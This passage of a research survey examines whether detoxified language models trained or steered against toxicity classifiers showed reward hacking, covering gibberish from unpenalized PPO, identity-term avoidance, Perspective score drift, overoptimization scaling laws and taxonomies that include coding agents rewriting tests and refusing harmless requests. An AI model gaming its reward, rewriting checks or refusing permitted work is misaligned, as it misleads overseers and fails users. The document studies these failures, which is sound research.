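A sentence that makes the text more toxic gets a negative reward, and one that leaves the toxicity unchanged gets zero. When the rewards are summed, the intermediate scores cancel and the total is T(empty text) − T(y), which differs from 1 − T(y) only by a constant. Unless later rewards are discounted, both versions therefore favor the same finished texts. The sentence-level version only adds information about where the toxicity arose.

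The table shows the highest toxicity score among four continuations of up to 48 tokens, averaged over prompts.

| Model | Highest toxicity of four | Perplexity of output | Word-pair diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.192 | 9.58 | 0.947 |
| PPO, one reward per text | 0.130 | 11.75 | 0.943 |
| PPO, one reward per sentence | 0.081 | 9.77 | 0.949 |

Perplexity rose by 23 percent with one reward per text but only 2 percent with one per sentence, although toxicity fell much further with sentence-level rewards. Much of the loss of fluency in the ordinary PPO run therefore probably came from imprecise training. If it had come from exploiting Perspective's flaws, one would expect a greater loss in the run that improved Perspective's score more. Perspective was used for both the reward and the evaluation, so the toxicity figures lack an independent check.

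Li, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning with Token-level Feedback for Controllable Text Generation*, rewarded each token according to how it changed their classifier's score for the text. They worried that a model trained on the exact rewards would learn to "flatter" the classifier's scoring pattern and lose variety, so they sorted the rewards into intervals and added random noise to each one, keeping it within its interval. This preserved large differences between rewards but mostly removed small ones, which are more likely to reflect the classifier's quirks.

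Their classifier learned from Jigsaw's comments, and Perspective served only as the judge.

| Method | Toxicity probability | Perplexity of output | Diversity of three-word runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.130 | 18.22 | 0.82 |
| Quark | 0.118 | 17.23 | 0.81 |
| Token-level rewards | 0.105 | 15.45 | 0.80 |

Token-level rewards gave the lowest toxicity and the most predictable text, with perplexity 15 percent below PPO's. Diversity was slightly lower than with the other two methods, although the noise was meant to increase it.

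The table also shows roughly how much a model's score improves when it is trained on the classifier that scores it. Quark's toxicity probability was 0.035 in Lu and colleagues' paper, where Perspective supplied the reward, and 0.118 here, where Li and colleagues apparently trained it on their own classifier. Some of the difference may come from Li and colleagues' use of their own implementation and from changes to Perspective between the two papers.

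### How far Perspective's scores moved

Pozzobon and colleagues measured these changes in February 2023 by re-scoring RealToxicityPrompts, which dated from 2020. The number of prompts labeled toxic fell by almost half, from 21,744 to 11,676. About 10,000 prompts lost the label and 232 gained it.

Many of the changes were corrections. The score for an opening about Semen Padang, an Indonesian football club, dropped from 0.87 to 0.01, and the score for "Arthropods are invertebrate animals that" dropped from 0.84 to 0.11. Some openings with unusual swearwords went from low scores to high ones. A model trained on the 2020 version would have lost reward for writing about arthropods, and its developers could not have seen the error by scoring the model's output with the same version.

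The updates also changed rankings. The team re-scored the results of 37 models on HELM, a public benchmark for language models that had been running for less than six months. The share of toxic outputs changed for 13 of them, which shifted 24 positions in the ranking. OpenAI's text-curie-001 moved from 35th place to 23rd. Among detoxification methods, UDDIA, which Yang and colleagues had published months earlier, now looked more toxic relative to the others than in the original results, and DAPT looked less toxic.

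Many researchers who re-score their continuations with the current version mistakenly still use 2020 scores to divide the prompts into toxic and non-toxic. The "toxic" group then includes harmless openings like the one about the football club, so models seem less toxic on it than they would if both scores came from the same version.

Abadal Lloret and colleagues report that ALT reduces toxicity by 62 percent compared with PPO, but the two scores date from different years. ALT's expected maximum toxicity of 0.082 is from autumn 2023, while PPO's 0.218 is Lu and colleagues' figure from 2022. When Abadal Lloret's team scored the released Quark model with the newer Perspective, its score dropped from 0.196 to 0.148. If PPO's score had fallen by the same proportion, ALT's advantage would be about 50 percent.

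The new Quark score also tests for reward hacking. If Quark had relied on quirks found only in the 2022 version of the classifier, a later version should have flagged some of the toxic text that the earlier one missed. Instead, Quark's toxicity probability fell from 0.035 to 0.018. This test is weak because the two versions probably share most of their training data and because scores were falling generally.

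### Agreement between two judges

Open classifiers avoid silent updates because anyone can keep a copy. *On the Low-Rank Parametrization of Reward Models for Controlled Language Generation* uses an open classifier alongside Perspective to evaluate a form of reward-augmented decoding. A reward model rates the possible next tokens, and the program multiplies the ratings by a steering weight and adds them to GPT-2's scores for those tokens. The table shows a version with a reward model trained directly on Jigsaw's rated comments.

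| Steering weight | Expected maximum toxicity, Perspective | Expected maximum toxicity, open classifier | Perplexity of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.278 | 0.257 | 11.7 |
| 100 | 0.143 | 0.084 | 14.8 |
| 200 | 0.113 | 0.056 | 25.3 |
| 300 | 0.102 | 0.050 | 45.8 |

Toxicity scores from both classifiers fall at every step, so the steering is unlikely to be merely exploiting a quirk of one of them. But between weights of 200 and 300, both scores improve only slightly while perplexity rises by 81 percent, and the setting with the lowest toxicity scores is also the least fluent.

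The size of the improvement depends on the classifier. Raising the weight from 10 to 100 cut the toxicity probability from 0.097 to 0.004 with Perspective, a factor of 24, but only from 0.238 to 0.063 with the open classifier, a factor of about 4. Perspective's shared background with the reward model may have inflated the larger reduction, although the two classifiers may also differ in how readily they give scores above 0.5.

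The two classifiers agree on the broad pattern but can rank close results differently. At a weight of 100, the version in the table had a slightly lower expected maximum toxicity than the original method under Perspective (0.143 against 0.149) but a higher one under the open classifier (0.084 against 0.072).

### After Perspective

Perspective closes at the end of 2026, and Jigsaw will not help users move to another tool. Jigsaw attributes the closure to progress in AI and lower demand for a standalone tool of this kind. From 2027, researchers won't be able to re-score older models' output with Perspective, so they can't compare a new method with the published figures on equal terms.

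Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 data sets. Researchers can use them to measure how closely a new classifier matches Perspective, but not to determine how Perspective would have scored a new model's output. The most widely used open alternative, Detoxify, was trained on Jigsaw's public data, so it shares that data's definition of toxicity. Its documentation warns that it scores profanity as toxic regardless of the writer's tone or intent. For new evaluations, Hartmann and colleagues recommend human labels where possible, or calibrated open classifiers reported alongside them.

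## What the cases share and whether they were reward hacking

Because a toxicity classifier rewards text for what it omits, a model can score well by leaving out insults, but also by leaving out a subject, a dialect, a word essential to the point, or any meaning at all. Most of the damage in the detoxification studies came from these other omissions.

The table compares the main cases. Its last column lists which of the four tests for reward hacking each case meets: (1) the optimized score improved, (2) an independent measure did not improve accordingly, (3) the gap between them grew with optimization pressure, and (4) a specific flaw in the optimized score explains the change.

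| Case | Source of the score | Pressure | Judges | What went wrong | Tests met |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot rewarded for questions (for comparison) | Rule about question words and question marks | REINFORCE, no KL penalty | Crowd workers | One question, repeated | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| Chatbot rewarded for non-toxic replies | Classifier of rated comments | REINFORCE or VHRL, no KL penalty | Crowd workers, but not on toxicity | No clear damage | 1 |
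| GPT-2 and social norms | Norm classifier | Policy gradient | Human judges | People saw a smaller gain than the classifier did | 1, partly 2 |
| GeDi on tweets | Guide model trained on rated comments | Several steering strengths | Crowd workers, perplexity | Off-topic, disfluent text, worst in African-American English | 1, 2, 3, probably 4 |
| DeepMind's filters and PPLM | Perspective and two other classifiers | Three filter thresholds, best of four, steering | Paid raters, Perspective | Higher loss on text by and about minorities | 1, 4, and 3 for the losses |
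| Quark and PPO | Perspective | Long training with a KL penalty | Human raters, Perspective | Nothing that raters noticed | 1 |
| Quark on its best fifth | Perspective | Stricter selection | Perspective, perplexity, diversity | Disfluency, little variety | 1, 2, 3 |
| Reinforce-Detoxify | Six-task classifier | PPO, target of 18 nats | Perspective | Higher perplexity on religion | 1 |
| Reinforce-Detoxify without the penalty | Six-task classifier | PPO, no KL penalty | None (five printed samples) | Repetition, word fragments | 3; score not reported |
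| ALT without the penalty | Toxicity classifier | No KL penalty | The researchers' own description | Gibberish | 1, 2, 3 |
| Reward-augmented decoding | Reward model trained on Jigsaw's comments | Weights from 10 to 300 | Two classifiers, perplexity | Disfluency at high weights | 1, and 2 and 3 for fluency |
| Rewriting with GRPO | Toxicity and similarity models | λ from 1 to 7 | Separate models | Slight loss of fluency, no proven shortening | 1 |
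| Deleting listed words | None (fixed rule) | None | Crowd workers | Lost meaning in English | Not applicable |

Only the chatbot that repeated its question meets all four tests without much doubt, and its reward had nothing to do with toxicity. In the toxicity cases, the worst text came from trained policies (Quark on its best fifth and the two runs without a KL penalty), but nobody has found a classifier error that would explain it. The best-documented errors concern the word "gay" and African-American English, and the damage there came from filters and steering rather than trained policies. Several teams trained policies against classifiers that probably had these biases, but none counted how often the policy mentioned the groups before and after training.

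### Passing on a bias or finding a flaw

A data filter only passes on the classifier's bias, while policy training can also find text that the classifier scores well but no person ever wrote. This difference matters for predicting or repairing the damage, though hardly to a reader whose dialect the model can no longer continue. A developer can estimate what a filter will remove by running it on human text. Perspective gave high toxicity scores to tweets in African-American English much more often than to White-aligned ones, so DeepMind's team could have expected uneven losses before training a model. A developer could not have predicted the strings of "cour" and "prec" that Faal and Schmitt got without a penalty by testing the classifier on human comments. Better labels would largely fix the filter, but an unpenalized policy could still end up producing nonsense even if the classifier judged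 every human comment correctly.

GeDi avoided African-American English, probably because its guide model had learned a biased association. Its early version also ended texts mid-sentence because that raised the guide's confidence, and this second behavior is much closer to reward hacking. The term doesn't fit a data filter's side effects well, since filtering involves no search for a higher score.

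### From hacked rewards to overoptimized ones

The term "reward hacking" is older than any of these studies. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) applied it to agents in general, such as a program that finds a memory bug in its own reward function. It also warned that a learned reward over many dimensions may be vulnerable to hacking if its values are pathologically high along even one of them. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) divided reward hacking into reward gaming, in which the reward function wrongly gives a high reward to bad behavior, and reward tampering, in which the agent interferes with the process that produces the reward, for instance by changing the code. Detoxified models only wrote text for a classifier to score, so any reward hacking they did was reward gaming.

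The first cases of reward hacking in training from human preferences came from robots and video games. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) cites a robot that exploited its reward model in 2017 by moving between the camera and the object it was supposed to grasp, and many agents that exploited learned rewards in Atari games in 2018. Ziegler and colleagues found the problem in language models in 2019, and one of their experiments closely resembles detoxification. They rewarded GPT-2 for positive text, using the log odds from a product-review classifier, which have no upper limit. Without a KL penalty, the model continued a passage about a woman in love with "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" A second sample for the same passage was identical. Adding a bonus for varied output changed the words but didn't make the text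 more coherent.

They had expected this. In their style experiments, the reward covered only style, and they relied on the KL penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic. A coding error showed how much the penalty contributed. The error trained another policy to produce the text that people rated worst, but the KL penalty still kept its output close to natural language, so the model wrote sexually explicit text instead of gibberish.

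In the summarization experiment by Ziegler and colleagues, the models copied whole sentences 71 percent of the time from Reddit posts and 98 percent of the time from news articles. Labelers preferred these summaries to human-written ones in 96 percent of comparisons for Reddit and 84 percent for news. The researchers suspected that some labelers checked mainly for copying, because that was quick, and that the models had exploited the habit. Human judgment is therefore a less independent check when the same people supply the reward. The raters in the detoxification studies had no part in the training, so the models could not have learned their habits.

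A year later, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, measured the decline directly. They trained a reward model on human choices between summaries, optimized policies against it with many different KL penalties, and asked labelers to compare each policy's summaries with human-written ones. Light optimization improved the summaries, but with heavier optimization the labelers' preference fell well below what the reward model predicted, and eventually the model's scores were negatively correlated with human preference. The team called this over-optimization and also found it with ROUGE, an older formula that counts the words a summary shares with a reference. Summary quality peaked sooner and at a lower level when they optimized for ROUGE than when they used the reward model.

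Stiennon and colleagues also found that their reward model was biased toward longer summaries. When labelers had improved a summary by shortening it, the reward model preferred the better version 62.6 percent of the time, while human evaluators preferred it 76.4 percent of the time. This bias arose because a summary has to contain something to score well. A toxicity classifier, by contrast, tends to favor text with less content.

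Their policies also moved much further from their starting points than most detoxified models did. Of the policies whose samples they printed, the most extreme was 250 nats from its starting point. Its summaries had at most 48 tokens, so that is more than 5 nats per token, compared with Faal and Schmitt's target of 0.9. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) later cited the study as an example of reward hacking in language models.

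Detoxification researchers mostly used terms other than "reward hacking". Saleh and colleagues wrote about exploiting a reward, Dathathri and colleagues about "fooling examples", and Li and colleagues about flattering a classifier. In their abstracts and introductions, Lu and colleagues describe detoxification as unlearning unwanted behavior, and Welbl and colleagues describe a trade-off between toxicity scores and coverage of marginalized groups. Neither team mentions reward hacking or overoptimization there.

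The term "reward hacking" does appear in related work from 2024. De Langis and colleagues used it to describe repetitive text from a policy trained on style classifiers. *Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming* used it when a RoBERTa hate-speech classifier gave high rewards to prompts that did not provoke toxic replies.

### When is a reward hackable?

The first formal definition of reward hacking came from Skalse and colleagues in 2022. Let J_proxy(π) be the average proxy reward that a policy π earns and J_true(π) its average true reward. The two rewards are hackable if there are policies π and π′ for which

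J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

Moving from π to π′ then looks like progress but makes things worse. Skalse and colleagues prove that if a policy can assign any probabilities to its actions, as a language model can, almost every proxy is hackable. The only exceptions are when one of the rewards is constant or both rank all policies the same way.

The condition is hard to escape because a single tie in the classifier's scores between texts that people value differently is enough to meet it. In an example with invented numbers, a sensible sentence and an empty pleasantry both score 0.98 for non-toxicity, but a reader values the sentence at 0.9 and the pleasantry at 0.1. Policy A always writes the sensible sentence. Policy B writes the pleasantry 99 percent of the time and otherwise a different good sentence, which scores 0.99 and which the reader also values at 0.9. B's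 average proxy reward is 0.9801, slightly above A's 0.98, but its average true reward is only 0.108, compared with A's 0.9.

By this definition, any realistic toxicity classifier is hackable, including Perspective in the Quark run, where raters noticed no damage. The definition is about what optimization could do, and Skalse and colleagues do not settle when limited optimization of a hackable proxy is safe.

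*Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the requirement too restrictive and proposes a definition with a threshold. As *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates it, a proxy is hackable if it correlates with the true reward on the behavior of a reference policy, but the policy that scores best on the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy.

The natural reference for detoxification is the original model. Perspective meets the first condition at least for toxicity, since its scores correlated with Gehman and colleagues' own ratings of GPT-2's text. The definition concerns the best possible policy, which real runs rarely reach, but the threshold is useful for judging them too. ALT's gibberish policy would be worse than GPT-2 for almost any purpose, while Quark's raters judged it at least as good as GPT-2. GeDi's text on tweets was less toxic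 but often irrelevant, so whether it was worse than the original model's depends on how much toxicity and relevance each count. The answer may also depend on the user, since GeDi could be an improvement on average and still be worse than the original model for speakers of African-American English.

### Proxy and gold

Having people evaluate a policy at every stage of training is expensive, so in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a 6-billion-parameter reward model, the "gold" model, in place of human evaluators. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller proxy models on those labels. They then optimized a policy against each proxy and measured the policy's gold score at every stage.

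The gold score first rose and then fell while the proxy score kept climbing. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the original policy, these formulas fit the gold score:

best of n samples: d · (α − β · d)

reinforcement learning: d · (α − β · log d)

Here α sets how fast the true gains come initially, and β, which is unrelated to the KL penalty's weight, sets how fast overoptimization reduces them. For best-of-n, setting the slope to zero puts the peak gold score at d = α/(2β), and the score returns to its starting value at d = α/β. Since the KL divergence is d squared, the whole gain is gone at four times the peak's KL divergence. For reinforcement learning, the same calculation gives a factor of about 7.4.

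Gao and colleagues found that larger proxy models and more training data delayed the decline. A larger policy did not make it start sooner, at least in the two sizes they compared. They describe overoptimization as a special case of reward hacking and include best-of-n sampling, which changes no weights. By that standard, DeepMind's output filter was also a form of optimization, though a weak one. Gao and colleagues list steering like GeDi's as another form of optimization pressure that still needed study.

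They found that reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling for the same improvement in score, so Faal and Schmitt's 18 nats under PPO represent much less selection than 18 nats under best-of-n would.

The KL penalty also did not produce better policies at a given distance from the original model. It only kept the policy from moving further away, much as stopping training early would. The gibberish runs may therefore have been ordinary runs that went too far. But Gao's proxies were trained to score good answers above bad ones, and a toxicity classifier is not, so the penalty may matter more when the reward comes from a toxicity classifier.

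Researchers still use this method, although the gold model may share errors with the proxies that learned from it. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. Their new formula, which includes the amount of preference data, explained 97 to 99 percent of the variation. They use the terms "overoptimization" and "reward hacking" interchangeably.

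### The missing curve

No detoxification study took a trusted second measure at many levels of pressure on one method. Several had one half of this design:

- Welbl and colleagues come closest with human judges, who rated text from many settings. But the settings mixed different methods, and none trained a policy on the score.
- Xu and colleagues varied GeDi's strength but report no human ratings at the different strengths, only perplexity.
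- *On the Low-Rank Parametrization of Reward Models for Controlled Language Generation* has the best range of pressure and a second toxicity classifier, but no human ratings.
- Lu and colleagues had people judge the standard version of Quark but not the version that degenerated.

A direct test would not be very expensive by the standards of this field. A team could train one policy against a toxicity classifier, save it at ten distances from the original model, and have three people rate 300 texts from each saved version. That would take 9,000 ratings for each question, about ten times what DeepMind collected for each of its settings.

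The raters would have to answer at least two questions, because text can become less toxic while its quality falls. Stiennon's labelers gave one overall preference, so nonsense automatically counted against a summary. In the detoxification studies, human raters never reported that toxicity rose again as the pressure increased. At worst, they saw a smaller improvement than the classifier measured, as with GPT-2 and social norms. The text instead lost fluency, variety and relevance. Human toxicity ratings might level off without rising again, while overall preference for the same models peaked and then fell.

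### Two readings of the evidence

The best evidence for calling these cases early reward hacking comes from the runs without a KL penalty. ALT's policy achieved the low toxicity it was rewarded for but lost something that the researchers wanted and had left out of the reward. Ziegler and colleagues got the same kind of failure with an unrelated classifier, so it is less likely to have been an accident of one training run. In GeDi's case, a probable flaw is known, and the damage grew with the pressure toward low toxicity. These failures were also unusually easy to see, since anyone can recognize a page of repeated fragments.

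On the other reading, most of the damage has ordinary causes. The classifiers picked up their bias against the word "gay" from their training comments, so when a filter passes that bias on, the problem is in the data. Welbl and colleagues point out that Perspective is outside its training domain when it scores a model's output. Wu and colleagues likewise describe Perspective as a reward model that was not trained on their policy's text. Too high a learning rate can explain the collapse of Hugging Face's largest models.

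Repetition can also arise without a flawed classifier. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) did the opposite of detoxification, rewarding a policy for getting offensive replies out of a chatbot. At the lowest KL penalty, 78 percent of the policy's questions contained the word "invisible". Where researchers kept the usual safeguards and asked people about toxicity, as with Quark and DeepMind's models, people generally confirmed that toxicity had fallen.

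In 2023, some chatbots refused to explain how to "kill" a computer process, apparently because of that word. Lambert similarly considers it inaccurate to blame the training method for these refusals, since the developers' data guidelines set the balance between safety and usefulness.

Some of these ordinary causes are compatible with reward hacking. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall in the gold score to distribution shift, because optimization pushes the policy toward text unlike anything the reward model learned from. A shift from online comments to tweets is a separate problem because it comes from the researchers' choice of test. But when PPO produces strings that no commenter ever typed, the training caused the shift. Biased labels are also compatible with reward hacking. The word "gay" correlates with toxic labels because people direct abuse at gay people, but removing the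 word doesn't make a text kinder. Gao and colleagues call selection on such a feature causal Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Unstable training is the real alternative to reward hacking, because it can ruin a model without raising its score.

The remaining disagreement is about what the classifier's score was meant to measure. If it was meant to measure whether a developer would want a model to write the text, the runs that produced gibberish were clearly reward hacking. If it was meant to measure only toxicity, gibberish was correctly given a high reward because it isn't toxic, and the only evidence of hacking is a few improvements that people judged to be smaller than the classifier's scores indicated.

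The broader interpretation better fits what these teams did. They changed a whole model to improve one score, and often only the KL penalty represented everything else they wanted. The worst runs show that the reward could be hacked, but they were mostly experiments in which researchers had deliberately removed that penalty or narrowed the training data. The evidence of hacking is much weaker for the finished models that the teams recommended.

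### How researchers classify such failures now

Recent work tends to separate the two problems. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* studies models trained on checklists of criteria, with another model checking whether each criterion is met. It distinguishes verifier failure, where the checker counts a criterion as met but better checkers do not, from limitations of the checklist itself. By this distinction, the classifier fails when it penalizes a harmless sentence about a gay couple, while a high score for gibberish is a limitation of the objective.

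*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) counts neglect of unmeasured qualities as one mechanism of reward hacking, and warns against combining different mechanisms into one rate. It also asks researchers to report whether the behavior persists after they close the loophole. Faal and Schmitt came close to such a test by using a less biased reward, but they had no policy trained on the uncorrected reward for comparison.

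Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, sort cases into four levels by what the model exploits: surface features of the text, shortcuts in reasoning, blind spots of the evaluator, and the surrounding software, such as tests that a coding agent rewrites. Avoiding an identity term would belong to the first level and producing gibberish probably to the third. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) counts refusing harmless requests and using fixed templates as hacking. It also raises the question of whether training created a failure or left an old one in place. That question applies to GPT-2, which already handled African-American English badly before anyone steered it.

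The simplest scheme, from *When RLHF Fails* (Abahana, 2026), compares a policy at two points in training and classifies the change by which way the learned reward and an outside judge's score moved. The last column applies this scheme to the detoxification cases, using human ratings or the researchers' own description as the judge where available.

| Class | Reward | Judge | Possible detoxification case |
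|---|---|---|---|
| Stable alignment | Up | Up | Quark, DeepMind's filters |
| Reward hacking | Up | Down | ALT without the penalty |
| Optimization collapse | Down | Down | Perhaps Hugging Face's collapsed runs |
| Proxy under-alignment | Down | Up | None documented |
| Conservative stagnation | Unchanged | Unchanged | Perhaps Hugging Face's 6-billion-parameter model |
| Evaluator gaming | Any | Two judges move in opposite directions | None documented |

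The scheme has no category for gains that appear in human ratings but are smaller there than in the classifier's scores, so GPT-2's training on social norms would count as stable alignment.

Abahana tested it on small models of about GPT-2's size, with Claude as the main judge of helpfulness. PPO without a KL penalty had the highest rate of reward hacking, 37 of 256 comparisons, or 14 percent. Both scores changed in 120 of those comparisons, which divided into 26 cases of stable alignment, 37 of reward hacking, 27 of collapse and 30 of under-alignment. If each score had been equally likely to rise or fall, independently of the other, each class would have had about 30 cases. A count of 37 is within the range of chance, so it is weak evidence that the policy exploited its reward. The reference models and those trained with DPO had no reward hacking, but neither score changed in 418 of their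 512 comparisons.

Abahana's other main finding depends less on that rate. In 3 of 12 settings, reward hacking appeared in the comparisons for individual prompts but not in the average scores. Averages can also hide the harm from detoxification when it falls on one group. Xu and colleagues found the extra loss of quality in African-American English only because they scored the two dialects separately.
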